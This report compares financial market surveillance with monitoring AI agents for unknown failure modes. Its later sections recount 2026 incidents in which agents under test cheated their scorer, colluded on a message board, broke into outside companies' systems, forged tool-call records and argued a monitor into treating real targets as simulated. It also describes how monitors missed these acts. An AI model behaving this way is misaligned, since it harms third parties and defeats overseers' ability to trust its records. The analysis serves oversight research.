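# What the history of financial market surveillance teaches about monitoring AI agents for unknown failure modes

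## Background: market surveillance, AI agents and unknown failure modes

In market surveillance, exchanges and regulators monitor orders and trades for signs of misconduct. They mostly use software that searches each day's records and passes what it finds to human analysts. They have done this for decades, and several of the largest schemes in that time were of a kind that nobody had described when the schemes began.

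Developers of AI agents now have a similar job. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, code or an account. Developers monitor agents for harmful behaviour, some of which may be an unknown failure mode, meaning a kind of harmful behaviour that nobody had described when the developers designed the monitoring. Markets are a plausible place to look for experience with this problem because they have many fast automated actors, traders can earn a great deal by exploiting loopholes in the rules, and there are long records of what surveillance caught and missed.

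### How an order becomes a trade

Suppose someone uses a mobile app to buy 25 shares of a listed company at $10 each. FINRA's *What Happens When You Place an Online Stock Order?* (2025) describes the steps that follow (FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is the body through which US brokers regulate themselves). The order goes first to the person's broker, which checks the order against its own legal obligations. The broker then either fills the order itself or sends it to an exchange, an alternative trading system (a venue outside the exchanges where buyers and sellers meet), or a wholesale dealer that often trades from its own inventory. The order becomes a trade once somebody takes the other side. The customer receives a confirmation for $250 and owns the shares within one business day.

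An exchange keeps unmatched orders in an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. Other traders read the book as evidence of supply and demand. Traders can usually cancel their orders before they are matched, and honest traders often do.

Large orders follow a much more complicated route. In *Equity Market Surveillance Today and the Path Ahead*, FINRA's president, Cook (2017), described an institution's order for around 9,000 shares that took more than 6,800 steps to complete. To reconstruct such a sequence, an investigator needs an audit trail, which is a time-stamped record of orders, changes, cancellations and trades that can be linked to those who made them.

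### Who watches, and for what

The exchanges watch their own markets, and Cook calls them the "front line regulators". The industry's self-regulators come next. In the United States, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) long filled this role. In 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange and became FINRA. According to FINRA's *Key Statistics*, it processed an average of 716 billion market events a day in 2024, up from 315 billion in 2020. In 2024 it also sent other authorities 1,369 referrals about market abuse, which are matters it had reviewed and passed on to investigators.

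The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the federal agency responsible for US securities markets. It supervises FINRA and the exchanges, which carry out most daily surveillance, but it also analyses market events and brings cases itself. In testimony to Congress, FINRA (2026) described its programme as a complement to the SEC's broader oversight. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures and related contracts. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) monitors wholesale electricity and natural gas markets, where a trader can move a price by selling actual gas as well as by placing orders. In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) does the equivalent work for financial markets, and British trading firms must report suspicious orders and trades to it.

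Much of what these bodies look for is market manipulation, which is trading or quoting intended to create a false price or a false impression of supply and demand. For example, a trader manipulates the market by buying heavily in the last minute of the day to lift the closing price at which a fund will value its holdings. The SEC's investor-education page *Market Manipulation* also includes spreading false information about a company, which trading records alone will not reveal.

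Spoofing is a form of manipulation in which a trader places orders they intend to cancel, so that others misread supply or demand. Suppose a trader owns 1,000 shares priced at $10.00 and wants to sell them at $10.05. The trader enters orders to buy 50,000 shares just below the market price. Others see what looks like strong demand and raise their bids. The trader then sells the 1,000 shares at $10.05 and cancels the buy orders. Cook describes "layering" in nearly the same terms.

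The CFTC's *Futures Glossary* defines wash trading as trading that gives the appearance of purchases and sales without market risk or any change in the trader's position. If one person trades the same 1,000 shares between two accounts ten times, the public record shows a volume of 10,000 shares even though nobody has really bought anything.

Insider trading is trading on information that an investor would want to know and that the public does not yet have. It differs in kind from abuses that rely on a false signal, because it need not involve one. The next example is a case of insider trading.

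### The path of one alert

Between 22 December 2022 and 6 February 2023, Tyler Loudon bought about 46,000 shares of TravelCenters of America, which runs truck stops. His wife worked on mergers at the oil company BP, and he had overheard her discussing BP's plan to buy TravelCenters. The orders themselves looked like any other investor's. On 16 February BP announced the purchase, TravelCenters stock rose nearly 71 per cent, and Loudon sold his shares for a profit of $1.76 million, according to the SEC's complaint (2024).

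Staff in FINRA's insider-trading programme monitor the market each day for news that moves a price significantly, then look for links between the people who traded before the news and the people who already knew it (Braine, *FINRA Plays a Vital Role in Exposing Insider Trading*). The condition that starts such a review can be quite elaborate. The best public description is of an older system, SONAR, which NASD put into service in December 2001. Goldberg, Kirkland and colleagues (2003) describe it in detail in *The NASD Securities Observation, News Analysis & Regulation System (SONAR)*.

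SONAR processed roughly 10,000 news stories and company filings a day and modelled the price and trading volume of 25,000 securities. For each security on each day it computed a set of features x₁ to xₙ, such as the return since the previous day, the volume traded and the type of news. It then combined them into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ))

A score above a chosen threshold produced an alert, an automatic notice that some activity met a condition for review. Analysts received 50 to 60 alerts a day. The weights w came from a statistical fit to training examples. Each week a team of analysts checked a selection of alerts and near-alerts, and their verdicts ("wanted" or "unwanted") became new training data. So although the method was statistical, its criteria for alerts came from cases that people had already recognised. Over 85 per cent of NASD's past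 insider-trading cases had involved five types of news, including mergers and acquisitions, so Loudon's trading would have been of a familiar kind.

An alert shows only that its condition was met, so the analyst first looks for an innocent explanation. According to FERC's *2025 Report on Enforcement* (2025), when an automatic test trips, staff check whether ordinary market conditions explain the activity, and "most often" they do. In one case, a company had for months sold gas at a hub in the western United States for less than other sellers charged, while holding financial positions that would gain if the price there fell. A manipulator would do the same, accepting a small loss on the gas to make a larger profit on the positions. FERC staff contacted the company and learned that it had also bought gas from producers and processors. Once they counted that gas, they saw that the positions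 were a hedge against falling prices, and they closed the matter.

The gas company's alert was a false positive, an alert on acceptable activity. A false negative is harmful activity that raised no alert. In fiscal year 2025 FERC's staff documented 3,700 reviews across gas and electricity, opened 60 closer inquiries and made 11 referrals to investigators. These figures may explain why people who run such systems worry about precision, the share of alerts that point to actual harm. They can't be used to calculate the base rate, the share of all monitored activity that is harmful, because nobody can count the harmful activity that raised no alert.

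In the TravelCenters matter, FINRA sent requests for information to both companies. Loudon's wife mentioned the request at home, and a week later Loudon confessed to her. She told her supervisor, BP's lawyers told FINRA, and within a few days FINRA referred the matter to the SEC and the Federal Bureau of Investigation. FINRA's authority covers brokers, so it could not itself have brought a case against a private investor. The SEC filed charges on 22 February 2024, and Loudon pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case. It is hard to tell whether FINRA's analysis would have found the link between husband and wife without the confession, but the case shows that an inquiry can bring out information that trading records do not contain.

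### AI agents, trajectories and monitors

An AI agent asked to fix a bug in a program might read the files, run the tests, edit some code, run the tests again and report that it has finished. Its trajectory is the full record of that run, including its messages, tool calls and their results, and any written reasoning. A monitor is a person, program or AI model that reads trajectories to flag harmful ones.

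According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, a 2026 guide, many failures, such as an endless loop or a faulty chain of reasoning, are hard to see in an agent's final output but plain in its trajectory. The guide recommends automatic alerts on unusual sequences of tool calls and on repeated failed steps. It also recommends that experts regularly read a sample of trajectories by hand, and that users have a way to report odd behaviour.

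Monitors that work during the run come in two main designs, which *Cadence* (2026) compares for coding agents. The first uses rules. LivePlan, for instance, turns the trajectory into a graph of actions and matches it against known bad patterns such as loops. Rule-based monitors are fast and precise, but developers must adjust the rules by hand for each new agent because different agents can take different actions. In the second design, an AI model reads the raw text of the trajectory at intervals. This covers a wider range of misbehaviour and is easier to transfer between agents, but if the agent keeps working while the model reads, a serious error may be impossible to repair by the time the model finishes.

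When a monitor flags something, it can halt the agent or refer the matter to a person. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* treats both responses as part of failure detection. It warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm its operators with alerts or miss critical failures.

### Known patterns, new variants and patterns with no description

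How well monitoring works depends on what the people doing it already know, and known patterns are the easiest to catch. A simple rule can catch a wash trade if the same person owns both accounts. Similarly, if an agent is told not to edit test files, a rule can flag every edit to one.

A new variant of a known pattern is harder to catch. Two friends with accounts at different brokers can pass shares back and forth as well as one person can, and a rule that compares owners' names will miss them. Traders can also spread one scheme over several markets. Cook reported that in the second quarter of 2017, 74 per cent of FINRA's cross-market alerts on shares concerned a participant acting across multiple markets, and 54 per cent concerned two or more participants acting together. Some of those alerts will have had innocent explanations. Catching a variant may take data from more brokers or markets,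 or a looser rule, but analysts still know what they are looking for.

AI judges can miss a pattern that nobody has described to them. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a test in which agents must repair known faults in real software. Some agents ran "git log", the standard command for listing a project's past changes, found the official repair in the history and copied it. The researchers showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from early 2026, which rated it as not suspicious, "a routine investigation step". After they gave it the report that described the trick, it recognised the problem. This is a single action, and the model has since had successors. Zhong and colleagues argue that nobody can assume an AI judge will catch a category of misbehaviour it has not been primed to recognise, but they do not claim that such judges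 will always be unreliable. By 2026 agents had found a number of harmful strategies that nobody had listed.

A list of forbidden acts cannot meet this situation, because nobody has yet described the conduct it would need to forbid. Forbidding the individual steps would also stop honest work, since the steps are mostly ordinary. Programmers run "git log" every day, traders cancel orders every second, and all that Loudon visibly did was buy shares. The harm came from the purpose of the steps, or from a circumstance such as an answer left in the project's history.

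A better reply is to forbid the harm in general terms, as the law does with manipulation. A developer can do the same by telling a monitor to flag any form of cheating. A general ban covers acts that nobody foresaw, which matters for punishing them, but it doesn't detect them. Someone still has to recognize that an ordinary-seeming act falls under the ban, and the AI judge failed to do so.

Other methods don't need a description of each kind of wrongdoing. A screen is a statistical test run over many records to find results that honest behaviour would rarely produce. Anomaly detection flags behaviour that departs from a model of what is normal. Informants may know what happened. Once someone has described a pattern found in any of these ways, it is a known pattern and a rule can detect it.

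### Three stages of delay

Detection lag is the time from the start of a practice to its recognition by someone able to act. It has two stages, from the start to the first warning and from the first warning to recognition. A third stage, from recognition to action, comes after detection lag but is also useful to track, since harm can continue until someone acts.

The TravelCenters case shows these stages. The SEC's notice of the final judgment (2024) dates Loudon's first purchase to 22 December 2022. The first event that could have alerted anyone was the price jump on 16 February, eight weeks later. Recognition took roughly two more months and came with the confession, which finanzen.at's *US SEC Charges Man for Making $1.7 Mln by Eavesdropping* dates to April 2023. The SEC brought charges some ten months after that. This last and longest delay probably cost other investors little because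 Loudon had long since sold the shares, but if a scheme is still running, most of the damage could happen during such a delay.

Each stage calls for a different remedy. Fuller records and wider screening can produce the first warning sooner, but they do little to help people understand or believe a warning they already have. Recognition is likely to be slow when the pattern has never been described, because the reader has no category for the warning. The time from recognition to action depends on legal powers or, for an AI agent, on whether someone can shut off its access.

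For agents, the whole sequence may happen within a day. For example, an agent deletes a customer database at its fortieth step, a periodic monitor flags the deletion at the fiftieth, and an engineer reads the flag the next morning and revokes the agent's access. Partnership on AI counts deleting data, making payments and sending messages among irreversible actions. If the agent's first harmful step is one of these, even a warning seconds later is too late to prevent the harm.

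## Harmful strategies that AI agents have found by themselves

Researchers first saw programs find harmful strategies by themselves in simulated markets, where a learning program can try many thousands of trades and repeat the ones that make money. In 2026 this also happened outside simulations, when agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real companies' systems during tests of the agents' hacking skills. Some of these break-ins went unrecognised for months.

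### A program that learned to move a benchmark

A financial benchmark is a published figure, such as an average of a day's trading prices, that contracts use to determine who owes what. Anyone who holds such a contract has a reason to try to move the benchmark, even if the trades that move it lose money. Suppose a contract pays a fund $10,000 for every cent a benchmark rises. If the fund can raise the benchmark by two cents by overpaying $5,000 for shares, it makes a net gain of $15,000.

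*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) simulates a market with a manipulator of this kind. The other traders follow "zero-intelligence" strategies, which are simple fixed rules with some randomness and no learning. One version of the manipulator also follows a fixed rule. The other uses deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned more. The reward is profit, including the gain on the benchmark.

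The manipulator earned less from its trades but much more from the benchmark. The traders as a group gained less from trading than they would have without the manipulation. The manipulator's benchmark gain and everyone's trading gains add up to a higher total than before, but that total leaves out the other side of the benchmark contracts. Shearer and Rauterberg point out that, under natural assumptions, whoever held that side lost. Those people may never have traded in this market, so a surveillance team that reads only this market's records would not see their losses.

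The researchers gave the program the benchmark position, which supplied the motive for manipulation. The simulated traders also followed fixed rules, so they couldn't grow suspicious and change how they traded, as professionals might. Still, the simulation suggests that once the position exists, an instruction to make money is enough to produce manipulation. FERC's staff had the same pattern in mind when they questioned the gas company. A rule that compares trading losses with related positions should work on a program as well as on a person, provided analysts can see both the losses and the positions.

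*Can Algorithms Learn to Manipulate the Order Book in Electronic Markets?* (Cartea, 2023) uses a deliberately small model of an order book to derive the conditions under which a learning algorithm will learn to spoof. The conditions depend on quantities that are easy to estimate from market data, and data from the Nasdaq exchange met them. A firm could therefore train a program only to make a profit and end up with one that spoofs, and it would then be hard to say who intended to cancel the orders. This is not evidence that any program has spoofed on Nasdaq.

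### Collusion with no messages to find

Learning programs can reach profits similar to those of competitors who collude by agreement, but without leaving an agreement for an investigator to find. Calvano and colleagues showed this in 2020 for simulated sellers. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), their pricing programs learned, without communicating, to charge more than the competitive price and to punish any program that undercut the others.

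In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) asked whether the same could happen in a financial market. They started from Albert Kyle's 1985 model, in which informed speculators know something about what an asset is really worth and noise traders buy and sell for unrelated reasons. The price responds to the total of all orders, so an informed speculator who buys heavily pushes the price up and reveals what they know. As a group, the speculators would do best to trade cautiously and make their information last, but each can gain individually by trading a little more than the rest.

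Dou and colleagues first worked out in theory when speculators could sustain collusion. They then replaced the speculators with reinforcement-learning programs and ran simulations. Yang (2025), who discussed the paper at a workshop, describes the programs as Q-learners that play an endlessly repeated version of the game. A Q-learner keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth in each situation and revises it after every round. Program i, in situation s, looks for the order xᵢ that achieves

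Vᵢ(s) = max { E[uᵢ | s, xᵢ] + ρ E[Vᵢ(s′) | s, xᵢ] }

where uᵢ is the profit from the current round, s′ is the situation in the next round, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. Nothing in this objective refers to helping a rival. The programs nonetheless settled on profits above the competitive level, and they did so by two different routes.

One route is a price trigger. Each program trades cautiously as long as the price is consistent with everyone trading cautiously, and an unexpected price sets off a period of aggressive trading that lowers all their profits. Suppose two programs each earn 10 a round when both are cautious and 6 when both are aggressive, and a program that turns aggressive against a cautious rival earns 14. Suppose also that one aggressive round makes the rival aggressive for good, and that each round's earnings are weighted at ρ = 0.9 times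 the round before. Lasting caution is then worth 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100, while turning aggressive is worth 14 at once and 54 afterwards, or 68. In this example, caution earns more whenever ρ is above one half. Dou and colleagues found price triggers when many investors ignored information and noise trading carried little risk. The second condition makes sense because the programs observe only prices, and in a noisy market they cannot distinguish a rival's aggression from another trader's random order.

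The other route works in noisier conditions and depends on a mistake that Dou and colleagues call over-pruning. A program tries a large order, and by bad luck the noise traders move the price against it. The program lowers its estimate of how profitable large orders are and stops placing them, so it never gets the later results that would have corrected the estimate. Overestimates caused by good luck don't last as long, because the program repeats the order and soon learns better. If every program learns this way, they all trade too cautiously because of their own separate errors, and their shared caution makes them all more profitable.

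The programs harm the rest of the market by under-reacting to the information they have. Prices then carry less information and the market becomes less liquid, meaning that it is harder to trade without moving the price. Programs that quote prices to others may have a similar tendency. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) reports that Cont and Xiong found in 2024 that simulated market makers learned to keep the gap between their buying and selling prices above the competitive level.

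Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this "collusion", counting 322 uses of the word and its variants in 44 pages and asking how there can be secret agreements without agreements. The objection to the word seems fair. In a passage quoted by Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, the economists say that the programs need no explicit coordination of the kind that breaks antitrust rules. But other investors lose just as much whatever the behavior is called, and it is harder to police if no law clearly covers it.

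The results also describe only programs that have finished learning, in a market whose rules and participants stay the same. Real firms change their programs all the time, and how often those programs reach such an outcome is an open question. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* raises a related worry that does not depend on the details of Q-learning. Markets can cope with naive traders when their errors are independent, but agents that run on the same underlying model may make the same errors at the same time.

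Dou and Goldstein have since studied programs that plan. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026), informed AI speculators "could coordinate to manipulate positive-feedback investors", who buy because a price has risen and sell because it has fallen. If speculators bid a $10 share up to $10.50, trend followers may push it to $12, and the speculators can sell to them before the price drops back. A program that learns only from past rewards has to find this sequence by chance, but one with a model of how trend followers behave could work it out beforehand. The finding concerns what such speculators could do, and any real scheme would need enough trend followers to buy at the top. Such a scheme would be hard for a monitor to spot early because its first half consists of buying on good information, which is legal and common.

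### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The fullest account of the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 trajectories from the week of the attack.

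The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit one specified weakness in a piece of software and bring back a string of text, the "flag", as proof. Its creators estimate that the specified weakness cannot be exploited at all in 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs. The test therefore unintentionally gave many agents tasks they could not complete honestly, and OpenAI's agents rarely gave up. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents later discussed with one another.

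OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and noticed traces of other agents in an internal service for downloading software. One of them left a request for help there on the evening of 8 July. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found this improvised message board, and by 13 July about 1,200 had used it to exchange over 70,000 messages and files.

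The agents were trying to get a passing score. Within hours they had found a way to produce the flag for any task, which would have been enough to pass. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also read their trajectories and fail anyone who had got the flag by the wrong means. They spent several days trying to fool this check, although METR understands that OpenAI's version did not include it.

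The agents were surprisingly organised. One took on the role of coordinator and for a time sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 trajectories, 9 agents had received work that traced back to it. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task but might help the others learn something. The agents also quarrelled and got in each other's way, and METR is unsure how much the coordination helped them.

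The agents targeted Hugging Face because they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there and learn from them how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, and the next day agents began running their own commands on the company's servers. Roughly 700 agents took part, including over 90 per cent of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, and many joined out of a general inclination to help their peers. Some refused, and OpenAI quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical". Another hesitated to do unauthorised harm until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it took as authorisation.

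According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 production servers, reached internal credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also tampered with their own records. METR found 96 trajectories, about 7 per cent, in which at least one recorded tool call did not match what the agent had run. All of these were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people, but subtler forgeries might have gone unnoticed.

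These counts are approximate. The investigators had too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of it to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The copies made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and could in principle have lied. About 95 per cent of the attacking agents ran on the other model, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. This is relevant to the worry about shared errors in markets, because hundreds of copies of one model that reach the same bad idea are much less independent than hundreds of people would be.

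### The warnings before the break-in

An earlier board preceded the one of 8 July. OpenAI dates the first message to 12 May, when an agent in a training run lacked a file and left a note asking other agents for it. By 26 May, agents had also accessed the internet without permission, and around that time an internal team saw instances of both the messages and the unauthorized access.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about odd network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, another alert led responders to discover that agents had taken administrator control of the software service. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which wiped the board, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders of the response did not yet know that the board existed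 or understand why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The June alert was one that it failed to act on, since the people who handled it had the main facts right and still let the run continue.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that the company's AI-assisted anomaly detection had picked up an intrusion "earlier this week". Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent system was behind the attack, but not whose. On 19 July an alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity in its own systems, which the agents had also penetrated. The next day responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, contacted Hugging Face, and realised that the two companies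 were probably investigating the same incident.

OpenAI's AI monitors read agents' written reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but they did not run on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be true, but during the investigation OpenAI used hindsight to improve the monitor's ability to find these kinds of behaviour. The current monitor's success would therefore be little evidence that the June version would have recognised what happened in July.

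### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. In each, an outside partner had built an exercise in which a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden flag. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected, and it attacked real organisations.

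The three models behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. In four separate runs it recognised that the company was real and attacked anyway, in some cases on the theory that the company must be part of the exercise. It reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python programmers install their software. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it, and one of them belonged to a security company whose credentials the model then used. Early on, the model had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then talked itself into believing that it was in a simulation.
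- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

In August, staff gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR found a set that the first search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions one further case, which the UK AI Security Institute found in its own tests of Mythos 5 and reported on 4 August.

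In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that reading and said it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had re-run Mythos 5 from points partway through its trajectory, with edited evidence. When the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model had originally decided to stop, but it kept attacking in most re-runs, which made that decision less reassuring. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

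### How long detection took

These strategies went unnoticed for anywhere from about an hour to about seven months. The dates below come from OpenAI, Hugging Face, METR and Anthropic.

| Incident | When it happened (2026) | Who noticed first | By what means | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' message boards | From 12 May | An internal OpenAI team, around 26 May | Not stated | About two weeks to the first sighting; nearly ten weeks until OpenAI began stopping the runs |
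| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | AI-assisted anomaly detection | About two days; no exact detection time given |
| Renewed intrusion into OpenAI's own systems | 13–19 July | OpenAI | Security alert | About six days |
| Claude Mythos 5's malicious package | April or later; no exact date given | PyPI | Automatic security system | About an hour to removal; Anthropic learned of it on 24 July |
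| Break-ins by Claude Opus 4.7 and the internal model | April or later; no exact dates given | Anthropic, 24 July | Review of stored trajectories | Unknown, but under four months |
| Break-in by an early Claude Opus 4.6 | January; no day given | Anthropic, in August; no day given | Review of stored trajectories | About seven months |

The quickest detections came from ordinary security systems at the affected organisations. PyPI removed the package without needing to know that an AI model had written it. But affected organisations did not reliably detect incidents either. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the three organisations in its first report, and neither had noticed anything.

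The longest delays happened because nobody was reading the trajectories. Anthropic had kept them, so when news from a competitor prompted it to look, it was able to find three incidents in one day. The table therefore probably reflects where people had monitoring in place more than how strange each behaviour was. It also omits incidents that nobody has found yet, which have the longest lags.

### Which behaviours were new

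Most of what these agents did is already familiar. Security teams were watching for break-ins to company servers long before AI agents existed. Developers call cheating on a test reward hacking, meaning that an agent earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI illustrates it with a decade-old example of a boat-racing program that circled to collect the same targets instead of finishing the course. The benchmark manipulation and spoofing in the simulated markets are also old kinds of misconduct, though a program arrived at them in a new way. Over-pruning is a better candidate for something new, because it produces collusive profits without a plan or even a threat.

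The message board seems to be the clearest case of an unknown failure mode in the real incidents. Agents with different tasks formed a group, divided the work, gave up their own scores for the group and took orders from one another. OpenAI thinks the communication grew out of training in which it had taught agents to cooperate. On 27 June its staff could describe the board accurately but saw no reason to stop the run, which suggests that they had no category for what they saw. By July, however, some people at OpenAI already knew about the behaviour, although those who needed to know did not. Several researchers told METR that these models had been making such boards since at least May.

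Anthropic says its incidents do not represent a new kind of misalignment. It had seen milder forms of both problems before. In a simulated business, for example, Claude Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical and then found reasons to do it. But the situation was new, because Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within its bounds.

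A monitor can miss a known flaw when it appears in a new setting. When Anthropic ran its newer safeguards on the old transcripts, the monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Another set of monitors, which read the model's reasoning afterwards, caught the other incidents but missed Mythos 5's. The model had argued that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors treated this as true.

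The comparison with markets is weak here. A market investigator who finds odd trading can ask who made money from it, which would also expose the simulated benchmark manipulator. That question would not have helped at Hugging Face, where the agents were trying to find out how a scorer worked and had misunderstood it. Their motive is known because they wrote it down as they worked, which traders seldom do. Mythos 5 also wrote down its reasons, but they misled the monitor and, for a few weeks, the company.

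## Records kept before anyone knows what to look for

In July 2026 Anthropic could search its old tests for break-ins because it had kept their trajectories. A developer can improve a monitor at any time and run it over old records, but can't recover a run that was never logged. Similarly, someone who suspects a new kind of market manipulation has to test the idea on past trading, and may need details that looked useless at the time, such as orders cancelled before anyone traded against them. Whoever designs the records therefore has to decide what to keep without knowing what people will later look for. In 2010 US regulators discovered that their own records had large gaps.

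### Reconstructing the crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell about 5.5 per cent in five minutes and regained most of the loss in the next minute and a half. More than 300 stocks and funds fell by over 60 per cent, according to the SEC's account in the Federal Register (2012), and some shares that had cost $30 or more moments earlier sold for a penny or less.

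At first nobody could say whether manipulation, a mistake or a technical fault had caused the market plunge of 6 May 2010. Five days later Schapiro (2010), who chaired the SEC, told Congress in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010* that the agency could not point to a single cause or even rule out a "fat finger" error, in which someone types billions instead of millions. By 20 May she had six working hypotheses, which she set out in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010). The exchanges and FINRA had by then proposed a five-minute halt in any S&P 500 stock whose price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. They could propose this without knowing the cause because the halt responds to a symptom.

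Crenshaw (2023) recounts in *Statement Regarding the Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* that within ten days the SEC had gathered prices, times and volumes for over 19 billion shares, along with the best bid and offer on each exchange for every millisecond of the day. But many people suspected that buyers had withdrawn, and a withdrawal can be invisible in the best quotes. Suppose the best bid for a stock is for 1,000 shares at $30, with bids for another 50,000 shares just below it and the next bid at $20. If the bids for those 50,000 shares disappear, the best bid is still $30, but the next person to sell 5,000 shares gets $30 for the first 1,000 and $20 for the rest. To see this coming, an investigator needs the whole order book, including orders that never became trades.

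The futures side was easier because the most important contract, the E-mini future on the S&P 500 share index, traded on one exchange. According to A-Team Insight, the CFTC had all transactions and open positions by the next morning, but it had to ask for the full order book, which came to more than 14 million messages for the main E-mini contract alone. By early July its staff had a second-by-second analysis.

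The SEC's staff had to rebuild the order books of thousands of stocks that traded on many venues. Some exchanges could supply their books. For the others, staff tried to combine the audit trails that brokers and exchanges already kept. This failed mainly because they could not identify and remove duplicate records of the same order or put events from different sources in the right sequence. In the end they combined more than 5.3 billion records from four exchanges. It took nearly five months, and the result covered an estimated 90 per cent of the day's activity.

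The two agencies published their conclusions on 30 September. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that they described two liquidity crises, one in the E-mini and a second in individual stocks. The trigger was a large sale in a nervous market. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a CFTC commissioner's statement on the findings, puts the sale at 75,000 contracts worth over $4 billion. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the seller's program set its sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume and ignored price and time. Such a program could go wrong by selling faster when no new buyer has appeared. If 50,000 contracts change hands in one minute, it sells 4,500 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts back and forth until volume doubles, it sells 9,000.

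Staff used the order books to establish that buying interest fell in the E-mini before it fell in the stocks. The E-mini book also contained the orders of Navinder Sarao, whom US authorities did not charge with spoofing until 2015, so having a complete record did not mean that anyone recognised what was in it.

### What the older records left out

The SEC's 2012 rule details the problems with the existing records. Only one source, the Electronic Blue Sheets, named brokers' customers. It covered only completed trades and usually gave the date without the time, and regulators had to request it from each broker separately. Reconstructing one day's trading in one stock could take hundreds of requests.

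FINRA's own audit trail, OATS, followed orders through its member firms but left out activity on exchanges, market makers' own orders, options and the identity of customers. FINRA ran over 40 billion checks a day on the firms' reports and rejected almost 425,000 reports. The process was also slow, since FINRA typically began its comparisons between firms five business days after the data arrived.

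The missing customer identities caused both false positives and false negatives. Suppose a broker sends 10,000 orders to an exchange. One customer placed 900 of them and cancelled them all, while the others placed 9,100 and cancelled half. The broker's overall cancellation rate is 54.5 per cent, which looks ordinary and hides the one customer worth a closer look. A false positive can occur when several honest customers' orders together look like manipulation.

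The SEC argued that without a common customer identifier, "no amount of technical sophistication and securities market insight" could detect schemes spread over several brokers. This was probably too strong. FINRA had no such identifier in 2017, yet many of its cross-market alerts that year flagged participants who seemed to act together. An analyst still had to ask the brokers who was behind the orders.

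### The Consolidated Audit Trail

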